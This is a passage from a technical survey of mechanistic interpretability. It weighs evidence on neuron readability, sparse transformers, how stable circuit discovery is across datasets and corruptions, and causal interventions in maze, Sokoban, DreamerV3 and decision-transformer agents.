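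Independent work supports part of this. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what neurons add to the output instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and the writer of the fourth Gospel, and promotes "John" in both cases. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. But making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so neurons that are easy to read one at a time can still form a highly redundant mechanism.

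The main doubts concern scale and how Goodfire counted neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the research group inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of models that don't use experts. Goodfire's headline figure left out an expert that processes every token in the model it tested. Including this expert raises the share of active neurons that Goodfire's rule keeps from 7.8% to about 18%.

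These objections show that even a small share of a very large network can be too much to read, but they don't refute the claim that single neurons are often readable. A circuit for one behaviour may need far fewer neurons than a circuit for all of a model's predictions, as the agreement task shows. But a small average loss can hide the failure of a rare behaviour, so an auditor interested in that behaviour would have to measure it separately.

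### Training a network to be easier to read

One can train a network with fewer connections instead of looking for better units in a finished one. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. With so few connections per neuron, a network cannot easily spread a concept over many neurons.

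On 20 simple tasks, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with the same overall prediction loss. The circuit for one task, closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early MLP block produces two signals, one that detects quotation marks and one that distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

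Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and checks whether the result passes a threshold. If this explanation is right, a long enough list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The full model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence for a mechanism than another high faithfulness score on the original task.

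Setting more of a network's weights to zero makes it easier to interpret but worsens its predictions if the total number of weights is fixed. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights does better on both, but the researchers could not exceed tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers consider them unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Even in sparse models, the more complex circuits contain neurons that serve several functions.

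They therefore tried to connect a sparse model to an existing ordinary one by training maps, called bridges, that translate activations between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model's probability of choosing the other mark rose sharply. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the two models share some signals, but not that they share a whole circuit.

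Networks trained on the same task may learn different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 11 + 5 = 4. Small changes in architecture or starting weights led to different algorithms. The two main algorithms both place each number $a$ on a circle at an angle $\theta=wa$, where $w$ sets how far apart neighbouring numbers lie.

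The algorithm that they call the Clock adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates:

$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The Pizza algorithm starts from the midpoint of the two positions. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 3 have their midpoint in the direction of 2 o'clock, and so do 0 and 4. The midpoint of 10 and 6 points towards 8 o'clock, on the same line through the centre. All three pairs add up to 4, so the line identifies the answer. The score for each possible answer $c$ in the two algorithms is roughly

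$$\text{Clock: }\cos(w(a+b-c)),\qquad \text{Pizza: }\left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor in the Pizza score shrinks as $a$ and $b$ approach opposite sides of the circle. For 11 and 5, the midpoint is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. The trained networks avoid this problem by using several circles with different spacings, so a pair that is opposite on one circle is not opposite on the others.

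Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock, while networks that gave every token equal attention tended to learn the Pizza. Some networks ran both in parallel. The two algorithms are similar enough that they could be described as variants of a single method, but they predict different internal signals. An analyst who found the Clock in one network and assumed it in a sibling that had learned the Pizza would be wrong, even if both networks always gave the right answer. To tell the algorithms apart, the analyst can hold $a+b$ fixed, vary $a-b$, and check whether each circle's contribution to the right answer stays constant or fades.

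## How do the chosen task and inputs shape the circuit that is found?

A task such as IOI has no formal definition that a search algorithm can use. The analyst supplies a set of prompts, a corrupted version of each prompt and a measure of the output, and these three things stand in for the task. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the search as an attempt to estimate an average for each edge $e$:

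$$\mu_e=\mathbb{E}_{(x,x')}\left[S(e,x,x')\right]$$

Here $S$ is the change in output on the clean input $x$ when the edge instead carries its value from the corrupted input $x'$. The search estimates these averages from a sample of pairs and keeps the edges that matter most. The circuit therefore depends on the sample and the corruption method as well as the network.

### What a corrupted input leaves out

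*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* corrupts an IOI sentence by replacing only the second "John" with a random name. The models process text from left to right, so everything they compute before that word is the same in both runs. This includes the output of Wang and colleagues' Previous Token heads just after the first "John", where those heads act. These pairs therefore give that output a score of zero, even though the heads belong to the published circuit. Wang and colleagues could find the heads because their corruption changed all three names.

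The same problem arises in entity binding. A prompt lists which object is in each box, then names one box, and the model has to give the object inside. The corrupted prompts change only the box named at the end, so they cannot reveal a component that works only on the list, such as one that links each object to its box.

Some tasks have no obvious contrasting input. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) studies sentences in which a model matches a pronoun to the wrong profession because of gender bias. An analyst could corrupt such a sentence by changing the pronoun or swapping the professions, and each choice could pick out different components. Haklay and colleagues instead replaced signals with averages over four versions of the sentence.

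When Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise to GPT-2 small's input, the edges selected for the circuit changed with the amount of noise.

### Circuits for variants of one task

To find out whether a circuit for one version of a task works on another, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compares 32 variants of four tasks. The IOI variants change the order of the names, add a sentence of filler, use the passive voice, involve three people instead of two, or replace the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". For variants $i$ and $j$, the loss from using the wrong circuit is

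$$\Delta_{i\to j}=f(C_j,D_j)-f(C_i,D_j)$$

where $f(C,D)$ is the faithfulness of circuit $C$ on test prompts $D$. EAP-IG selected 5% of the edges for each circuit, in GPT-2 small and two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A transfer failed if the loss was larger than the noise from the choice of test prompts.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
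| IOI | 3 pairs | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Some losses were large. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit found on questions about the first of eight boxes scored 0.93 on such questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. In GPT-2 small, circuits did not transfer in both directions for any of the seven pairs of IOI variants. The model gets only 61% of the three-person prompts and 68% of the filler prompts right, so its errors may explain part of the failure to transfer.

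When only one circuit transfers, the mechanism for one variant may include the other's. For example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for two, but a circuit for adding two didn't work for three. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of separate mechanisms. However, the noise estimate doesn't cover the choice of prompts used to find each circuit, so an unlucky choice could also cause a failure.

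Combining different mechanisms in one dataset need not lower the score. The same researchers mixed addition and entity binding prompts and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

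The mixed circuit was mostly a combination of the two single-task circuits, since 98% of its edges appeared in at least one of them. An analyst who mistook the mixed prompts for one task could see the high scores and look for a single mechanism that doesn't exist.

To address this, the researchers propose grouping the prompts before searching for circuits. They score every edge on each prompt separately and record which edges account for 99% of that prompt's total score. They then compress each record to 20 numbers, cluster the prompts with similar records, and search for a circuit for each cluster.

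For the seven pairs that failed in both directions, clustering separated the variants well. All of the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity binding prompts were in clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random grouping. But the resulting circuits showed a clear split in only four of the seven pairs, compared with two pairs for random groups. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers also set the number of clusters to the number of variants, which an analyst with a new dataset wouldn't know. They therefore treat the clusters as hypotheses about where the mechanisms differ.

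### Resampled and reworded prompts

A second search on the same task can also return a different circuit. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual prompts and found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP's gradient-based estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

They then ran EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap samples, each drawn at random from the original dataset's prompts, with repeats allowed. They also tried newly generated prompts and paraphrases. The table gives the average overlap between two circuits' edges.

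| Model and task | Bootstrap samples | New prompts | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, IOI | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Greater-Than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Greater-Than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

Bootstrap samples changed the circuits much more than new prompts did, which is odd because bootstrapping is meant to imitate collecting new data. Repeats leave each sample with only about 63% of the distinct prompts, which would add some noise. But something else about the two conditions probably differed too, because Llama-3.2-1B's IOI circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap condition and 15% with new prompts. A circuit that disagrees with the model on two-thirds of prompts is a poor candidate for the mechanism. GPT-2 small's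 IOI circuits disagreed on only 11% in the bootstrap condition, so their overlap of 0.67 is more informative.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under bootstrapping is above 0.8. Seven of their eight combinations of model and task scored lower. They acknowledge that this measure counts every edge equally and could miss a stable core. The 330 Greater-Than circuits they produced by varying both the data and the method show some sign of such a core. Together, these circuits used only 464 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, and 94 edges appeared in at least 30% of the circuits.

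### Ordinary sentences on which the IOI circuit fails

Averages can hide errors on a recognisable group of prompts as well as on scattered ones. Suppose that 90% of prompts depend on edge A and the other 10% on edge B, and that each edge has an effect of 1 where it is used and 0 elsewhere. The average effect is then 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. A search that drops every edge below 0.2 keeps only A, and the resulting circuit scores 90% overall even though it fails on every prompt that depends on B.

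To look for such failures, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) measured the KL divergence between three published circuits and the full models on a million pairs of clean and corrupted inputs. It did this once with matched pairs, in which an IOI sentence and its corrupted version had the same place and object, and once with freely mixed pairs.

| Circuit | Mean, matched | 99th percentile, matched | Worst, matched | Mean, freely mixed |
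|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 | 5.15 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 | 3.91 |
| Greater-Than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 2.09 |

Free mixing made the IOI circuit's average divergence almost nine times as large. In many of the worst cases, the circuit output "them", which fit the corrupted sentence better than the clean one. The researchers defend free mixing because places and objects aren't part of the published explanation of IOI. This makes free mixing a reasonable test of the explanation, but a harder one than the test the circuit's discoverers used.

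The failures on matched pairs are harder to dismiss. In one example, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives someone a necklace. GPT-2 small correctly continues with "Stephen", but the circuit strongly favours "Jacob". Eight of the ten worst matched pairs involved a kiss, a necklace or a ring, although the dataset had five other objects. The researchers suspect that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts, but did not identify any.

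The corrupted inputs may be partly responsible for these failures. In four of those ten pairs, the corrupted sentence happened to contain one of the names from the clean sentence. Seven of the ten worst freely mixed Docstring pairs used the same corrupted input, and the circuit tended to copy the argument name "file" from it. By contrast, the Greater-Than circuit's top answer matched the model's even on its ten worst freely mixed pairs.

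About a thousand pairs are enough to estimate how bad the rare cases are. If an analyst draws 1,049 independent pairs, there is a 95% chance that the 99.5th percentile of their divergences is at least as high as the true 99th percentile. This bound covers only the kinds of prompt in the sample, so it would not reveal a failure on an object missing from the dataset. The analyst also has to sort the errors by object or place to notice that they form a group.

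### Scoring each position separately

Most automated methods add up an edge's scores over every position in the prompt. An edge that scores 5 at one word and −5 at another therefore totals 0, and an edge that scores 0.5 at each of ten words outranks one that scores 4 at a single word. Haklay and colleagues found that this cancellation changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges for IOI in GPT-2 small, while changing the sample of prompts changed only 3.9%.

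Their method scores each edge separately at each position and also scores the connections through which attention moves information between positions. To handle prompts of different lengths, it uses a schema that divides each prompt into labelled spans. For example, "War" and "Black Plague" could both be labelled as the subject in sentences about how long something lasted. The resulting circuits were as faithful as ordinary ones but had far fewer edges, and they also show where in the prompt each component matters.

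Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote schemas that worked about as well as human-written ones when the researchers also told it which words most influenced the model under study. Without this information, it put all four digits of the starting year in one span for the Greater-Than task, although the task depends on the last two.

Every prompt in a schema must have the same spans in the same order. If the spans label the two names by their roles, "Mary and John" and "John and Mary" need separate schemas, so the analyst still has to decide which prompts belong together.

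### A circuit for one prompt

Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, avoid averaging over a dataset by searching for a circuit that explains the answer to a single prompt. As with the IOI circuit, the usual faithfulness score can be far off on a single prompt. On one multiple-choice question, the full model scored −0.04 on the clean prompt and −0.16 on the corrupted one, while a circuit scored 0.10, which gives a faithfulness of about 2.15. Wu and Barez use a bounded score instead:

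$$\text{NDF}(C)=1-\min\left(\left|\frac{m(M)-m(C)}{m(M)-m(M')}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

Here $m(M)$ and $m(M')$ are the full model's results on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $m(C)$ is the circuit's result. In the example, the circuit's error of 0.14 is larger than the 0.12 gap between the full model's results on the two prompts, so the circuit scores 0.

Edge scores from one prompt are also noisy. With 1,000 edges, IOI circuits based on single prompts recovered less than 50% of GPT-2 small's performance on average, while a circuit based on the whole dataset recovered about 65%. This noise is a problem for the clustering method described earlier, which uses single-prompt scores.

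Wu and Barez respond by paraphrasing the prompt nine times, building a circuit from each version, and keeping the one that best matches the model on the original prompt. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, this produced circuits with an average score of 0.6 using 1.3% of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's edges. Without the paraphrases, circuits needed 51.7% of the edges to reach the same score.

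Picking the best of ten circuits on the same prompt used to score them favours lucky matches, but two results suggest that the matches are not due to luck alone. For one IOI prompt, 66 edges appeared in every 500-edge circuit, including the one based on the whole dataset. In a separate test, removing gender-related features found in the highest-scoring circuits reduced GPT-2 small's gender bias by 0.81 logits, compared with 0.23 for those from the lowest-scoring circuits. However, a circuit for one prompt yields no predictions about other prompts, so one of the best ways to test it is unavailable.

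### Guaranteeing stability when examples change

*Certified Circuits* guarantees that the components it certifies stay the same under small changes to the dataset. The method deletes each example with probability $p$, runs any discovery algorithm on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It certifies a component as part of the circuit if clearly more than a share $\tau$ of the runs include it, and as outside the circuit if clearly more than $\tau$ exclude it. Otherwise the method abstains and leaves the component out.

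The guarantee works because an edited example often plays no part in a run. If someone adds, removes or replaces $r$ examples, a run deletes all the affected examples with probability $p^r$, and the edits then make no difference to it. They can therefore change a component's share of the votes by at most $1-p^r$. A component that started above $\tau$ keeps its majority as long as

$$\tau-(1-p^r)\ge\tfrac12,\qquad\text{which allows}\qquad r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

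With $p=0.6$ and $\tau=0.95$, the settings used for image classifiers, the guarantee covers one edit.

*Certified Circuits* says that such edits leave the circuit itself unchanged, but the proof only shows that the majority vote stays the same. Suppose an algorithm always selects a component unless one odd example is present. Adding that example reduces the component's share of the votes from 100% to 60%. This is still a majority, but it is far below 95%, so a new run of the method would abstain.

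In tests on GPT-2 small, certified circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary EAP-IG circuits with 38% to 75% fewer edges. In an image classifier, certified circuits classified 95% of images correctly using 34% of the channels, while ordinary circuits classified 83% correctly using 70%. The channels left out of the circuit for digital watches mostly responded to hands and wrists. But the full network was right only 78% of the time, so the certified circuits did not reproduce its behaviour. The tests also used only pictures of each circuit's own class, so a digital-watch circuit that always output "digital watch" would have scored 100%.

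The guarantees for language tasks cover more edits, but they depend on very high deletion rates. For Greater-Than, covering 50 edits meant deleting each of 100 prompts with 99% probability. A run then keeps one prompt on average, and more than a third of runs keep none.

A stable circuit can also fail on a minority of prompts. In the example with edges A and B, B's average effect stays close to 0.1 in almost any large random sample. With a moderate deletion rate and a large dataset, the method would certify B as outside the circuit, and the circuit would still fail on the same tenth of the prompts.

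## What have interventions recovered in agents trained by reinforcement learning?

An agent's action changes what it observes next, whereas an IOI test ends once the language model completes the sentence. If an analyst ablates a component and lets the agent keep playing, the altered agent soon reaches situations the original never encountered, so comparing the two step by step no longer isolates the component's effect.

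One solution is action-level scoring, in which the analyst replays a fixed series of observations and compares the probabilities of the possible actions at each step. In episode-level scoring, the analyst instead lets the altered agent keep acting and records whether, or how, it finishes the task.

The two scores can disagree. Suppose an ablation lowers the probability of the right move from 99% to 97%. The change is small at any single step, but over 100 steps the chance of making no mistakes falls from 37% to 5%. In Sokoban, where a box pushed into a corner is stuck there, this could ruin many episodes. In a game that lets the agent undo its mistakes, it might only slow the agent down a little.

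Scoring whole episodes also takes a lot of computation. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied VPT (Video PreTraining), a Minecraft agent with 250 million parameters that learned from videos of human players and then from rewards. They started it about 100 times from the same spot, at equal distances from two villagers. It went to each villager about half the time, but in several episodes it ran past both, and once it turned round and left. Because VPT samples its actions at random, detecting the effect of one ablation could take hundreds or thousands of episodes, each using about 15 minutes of processor time. The researchers therefore compared action probabilities on recorded frames instead.

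Mini and colleagues used a score between these two extremes for their maze agent. It follows the shortest path to a chosen square and takes the geometric mean of the probabilities that the policy $\pi$ gives to the $t$ actions along it:

$$P_{\text{path}}=\left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

The root makes long and short paths comparable, but it can make control look better than it is. A score of 0.9 means a 35% chance of walking straight to a square ten steps away, and a 4% chance for one 30 steps away. The agent may still get there by a detour, which this score doesn't count.

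### Eleven channels that track the cheese

The maze agent is a convolutional network with 15 layers and 3.5 million parameters. In training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner, and the trained agent sometimes heads for the cheese and sometimes for that corner. Mini and colleagues focused on decision squares, where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge.

The main experiment was the swap described earlier, which replaced the values of the 11 cheese-tracking channels with values from another maze. The swap changed the agent's preferred action at the decision square in 40% of mazes when the cheese was in a different position in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same position. The 40% is hard to judge without knowing how often the action changes when the cheese itself moves. In many mazes the agent may take the same turn wherever the cheese is, so even swapping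 channels that fully captured the cheese's position could change the action in well under 100% of mazes.

A second experiment included a control. The researchers measured the average change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes:

| Channels swapped | Other maze has cheese in the same place | Other maze has cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
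| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the cheese's position differed, which supports the label. However, swapping them between mazes with the cheese in the same place still had 70% of the effect of a random swap. That swap should have had no effect if the channels carried only the cheese's position. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the result is weaker than their hypothesis predicts.

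They also tried to steer the agent by writing a false cheese position into the network. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in a single channel, to a high value often drew the agent towards the matching part of the maze. They chose the value by hand on one maze and used it on others. In 13-by-13 mazes with the cheese removed, the average path score was 0.647 when they edited this one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Making the single-channel edit stronger did not eliminate the gap, so the other channels also contribute.

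Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. The researchers conclude that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms outside the 11 channels. This is plausible, but some of the shortfall could come from the edits themselves. Real cheese produces a pattern of values across the channels, while each edit raised a single cell per channel.

Another experiment removed the cheese's effect on the entire layer. The researchers ran the network on a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference in activations while the agent faced the maze with cheese. Over 100 mazes, this greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese, and it often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from view. Adding the difference a second time did not make the agent seek cheese more strongly. The subtraction also worked in other mazes, but only if their cheese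 was within about two squares of the original position.

Because this subtraction changed all 128 channels, it doesn't show that the 11 are necessary. A direct test of necessity would leave the cheese in the maze, give only those 11 channels the values they have without cheese, and check whether the agent still finds the cheese. A test of sufficiency would ablate the other 117 channels and keep the 11. Mini and colleagues report neither test, and they didn't trace how the channels affect the final action. They give a well-supported account of one signal, tested in many mazes unlike those in training, but they don't explain how the network chooses between the cheese and the corner. Edits that placed the false cheese far from the route to the corner often failed, just as the agent often ignores real cheese there.

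Not all agents have dedicated channels of this kind. A later experiment used a smaller convolutional agent in Heist, a maze game where the agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order before it can reach a gem. The same channels responded to all four objects, and their average level depended on which object the agent needed next. In a cross-shaped maze with no locks, the agent normally went for the blue key 93% of the time. Adding the same number to every activation in one layer made it go for the green key 94% of the time.

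An analyst looking for a "green key channel" in this network would have found none, although the agent plainly distinguishes the keys. Adding the number probably mimics a later stage of the game, when the blue key is already gone, but the edit's success doesn't prove that the agent normally selects its target this way. Zero is within the activations' normal range, so setting them to zero in chosen regions of the maze gave stronger evidence. The agent then avoided those regions whatever object they contained, and editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this every time.

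### Steering a Sokoban agent onto the longer route

Sokoban is harder for an agent because one bad push can make a level unsolvable many moves later. Two research groups studied agents with the same design, DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). The network has three recurrent convolutional layers and runs through all of them three times before each action. Each layer has 32 channels, each a grid that corresponds to the board.

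Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, from the activations at each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto that square and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each probe chooses among four directions and "never". The probes did far better than ones given only the raw board, so the network had computed something about its future moves.

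To find out whether the agent uses this information, they added the probe's own vector for a chosen answer $k$ to the activations $g$ at a square:

$$g'_{x,y}=g_{x,y}+w_k$$

They designed levels with a short route and a long one, wrote "never" on squares along the short route, and wrote a direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the whole level by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar size.

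| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This episode-level evidence is strong because the agent has to carry out a different solution from start to finish. The control was necessary because random vectors also diverted the agent about 30% of the time, though this varied greatly between vectors, so disturbing the short route is sometimes enough to divert it. The researchers made the 200 levels of each type by reflecting and rotating 25 designs, so the levels are less varied than 200 separate designs would be.

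The agent's plans also improved with time. When Bush and colleagues made it stand still for five steps at the start of a level, the moves that probes read from its plans predicted its later moves steadily better. Early in training, the agent began to solve extra levels when given this thinking time, at about the point when probes could read its plans. This is a correlation, so the editing experiments remain the main evidence that the plans affect behaviour.

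### How the network stores, extends and prunes a plan

Taufeeque and colleagues studied another DRC network, which had trained for eight times as many steps, and found they could read its plans without probes. They inspected all 96 hidden-state channels and sorted them into labeled groups. To test the labels, they edited channels during 10,000 moves and counted how often the agent took the alternative action they had chosen.

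| Group | Channels | What a high value marks | Edits that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | The direction in which a box on this square will move | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 10 | The direction in which the agent will leave this square | 53.2% |
| Combined path | 29 | Two or more of these directions | – |
| Grid next action | 4 | The next action, at the agent's own square | 98.9% |
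| Pooled next action | 4 | The next action, copied to every square | 99.7% |
| Entity | 8 | Targets, and in some cases boxes or the agent | – |
| No label | 21 | Unclear | – |

Edits scored highest in the channels closest to the output, where an edit almost amounts to choosing the action. The box-movement score is better evidence about planning, because those channels affect the action only through later steps. Editing box and agent movement together worked 88.1% of the time.

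Agent-movement probes scored only 20.7% on this test, whereas the edits by Bush and colleagues changed the agent's route in at least 90% of levels. The two studies used different networks and probes, and they also scored the edits differently. Bush and colleagues used levels in which the agent had to walk some distance without pushing a box, edited several squares, and repeated the edit at each step. Taufeeque and colleagues tested single moves, including many where the agent was pushing a box and its own path channels had no influence. A signal can therefore control a whole route and still score poorly on randomly chosen actions.

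The first three groups in the table are the 59 path channels that hold the plan. To plan how to push a box from square 1 of a corridor to a target on square 5, for example, the network first puts a high value in a "push right" channel at square 1 and at square 4, from which a push would bring the box onto the target. It then applies kernels, small grids of weights that calculate each square's new value from the squares around it. One kernel extends the path forwards from square 1 to square 2, and another extends it backwards from square 4 to square 3, so the two halves meet and the plan is complete.

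Other kernels carry a path from one direction's channel into another's, which produces a turn. Their weights are smaller, so a path tends to go straight until something blocks it. Walls and targets add negative values that stop the path from extending further.

When a path runs into a dead end, the wall's negative value spreads back along the path through the same kernels that extended it, and erases the last few moves. A previously weaker alternative can then grow from an earlier square. Where two directions compete at one square, each channel suppresses the others, so soon only the strongest stays active. Zeroing the kernels through which "down" and "right" suppress each other left both plans active.

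Boxes may also need to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The network keeps the later move in a separate long-term channel, where the earlier move can't suppress it, and transfers it to a short-term channel once the earlier move is over.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the pruning mechanism on 512 levels. They found moments when a planned move lost more than half its strength just after a neighbouring square had turned negative, then reran them with the negative value made positive. This prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels, but only 48.9% in short-term channels. Backtracking thus explains most of the pruning in long-term plans but only about half of the cases tested in short-term ones. The researchers point out that short-term channels also use negative values to choose between directions and to avoid moves that would make the level unsolvable.

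### How complete is the Sokoban account?

The ablation results given earlier help show which channels the agent needs. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6% when the 59 path channels were ablated and by 10.5% when the other 37 were. This ablation removes only a channel's memory of the previous step, because the channel can still compute a new value from the current board. The other 37 channels include the next-action groups, which control the agent's move almost perfectly but don't need to remember anything. The 10.5% drop therefore measures how much the agent relies on the memory of these 37 channels, and greatly understates how much it relies on the channels themselves.

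The function of 21 of the 96 channels is unknown. Taufeeque and colleagues describe them as not very useful, but ablated them only together with the other non-path channels. The channel labels are also approximate. A linear model given the contents of each square and the agent's future moves predicted the box-movement channels with a correlation of 0.66 and the agent-movement channels with a correlation of 0.51. The researchers regard these correlations as lower bounds, because the model used yes-or-no features and could not represent plans that the agent considered and rejected.

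Their account also mostly leaves out the cell state, a second store of memory in each layer. Replacing its contents with an average at the start of each step lowered performance by 21%, so a full explanation would have to include it. Bush and colleagues had found and edited plans in this store. The account doesn't explain what determines when the agent leaves one box to work on another, or why moving the agent by one square can change which plan it selects.

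Sufficiency is the main test missing from this work. Taufeeque and colleagues did not ablate everything outside the mechanism they describe, so it has no faithfulness score to compare with those of language-model circuits. They did, however, run tests in unfamiliar situations, which most of those circuits lack.

One of these tests examined the agent's preference for short routes. If the network keeps whichever plan connects first, it should take a longer route when that route has a head start. The researchers put two partial plans in the agent's hidden state at the start, one for a 13-move route and one for a 7-move route. When both plans were two squares short of the target, the agent took the longer route, whose straighter path had built up a stronger signal. When the longer plan was three squares short and the shorter plan was two squares short, the agent took the shorter route. So the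 agent has no separate measure of length here, and it usually takes short routes because their plans are finished sooner.

The other test used boards larger than the 10-by-10 ones in training. The plan signals faded along long paths, which suggested that the kernels maintaining them were too weak. Multiplying these kernels by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares instead of 15 by 15. It also solved a 40-by-40 version of a level that it could previously solve at 20 by 20 but not at 30 by 30. (On larger boards, a small probe had to stand in for the network's final layers, which accept only the original size.)

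This repair is good evidence that the researchers found the cause of the failure. It is weaker evidence for the detailed account, because scaling only the path channels' kernels worked less well than scaling all the kernels that maintain the hidden state. Something outside the labelled path channels seems to help sustain long plans.

These details come from one network, so the researchers looked for the same structure in four others trained from different random starting weights. Using an automatic rule that labels channels by how well they predict future moves, they found 21 to 28 box-movement channels and 6 to 8 agent-movement channels in each. All four networks had short-term and long-term channels, as well as kernels that extend paths in both directions, and most showed clear suppression between directions. The first network's structure is therefore unlikely to be a fluke. But the researchers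 compared only channels and weights, and did not repeat the ablations or the steering on the other four.

### Small circuits, and actions that barely respond

Research on DreamerV3, an agent that learns to predict its environment as well as act in it, emphasizes sufficiency more than the Sokoban study does. *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* (Sobotka, 2025) used a gradient-based search to find the weights that let the agent store and use memories. As little as 0.16% of the agent's parameters was enough to retain its full performance on the task.

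The same masks also improved undertrained versions of the agent. This may be because the circuits emerge early in training, as Sobotka reports, and switching off the other weights removes interference. But choosing which weights to keep is also a way of training a network, as the experiments with learned masks on a reset language model suggested, so the mask may contain part of the solution. Applying the mask to a network with random weights would help separate these explanations, and deleting the weights it keeps from the finished agent would test whether the agent depends on them. Interventions on these circuits changed the agent's behaviour as intended 90% of the time on average, so the circuits are useful for control even if the intact agent also stores its memories elsewhere.

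Decision transformers are small enough for a more direct analysis. They learn from recorded episodes to choose actions that fit a requested total reward, so they can imitate a bad player as well as a good one. In *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, Joseph Bloom and Paul Colognese (2023) trained a decision transformer with one layer and two attention heads on recordings from a reinforcement learning agent. Its task was to reach a goal on a small grid without hitting moving obstacles.

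With an obstacle straight ahead and a high reward requested, the network almost never moved forward. Replacing one head's output with its average raised the probability of moving forward to 0.9. With the goal straight ahead and a reward of −1 requested, the network should not step onto the goal. When the agent approached from above, ablating the other head raised the probability of stepping onto it from about 0 to 0.48. When the agent approached from the left, ablating the MLP block raised the probability to 0.88. Avoiding the goal looks like one behaviour, but it depends on different components in different positions.

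These results show that each component was necessary on the example boards. Bloom and Colognese present the work as a proof of concept, not rigorous evidence. They did not report success rates over many boards, or whether the components they identified are sufficient or complete.

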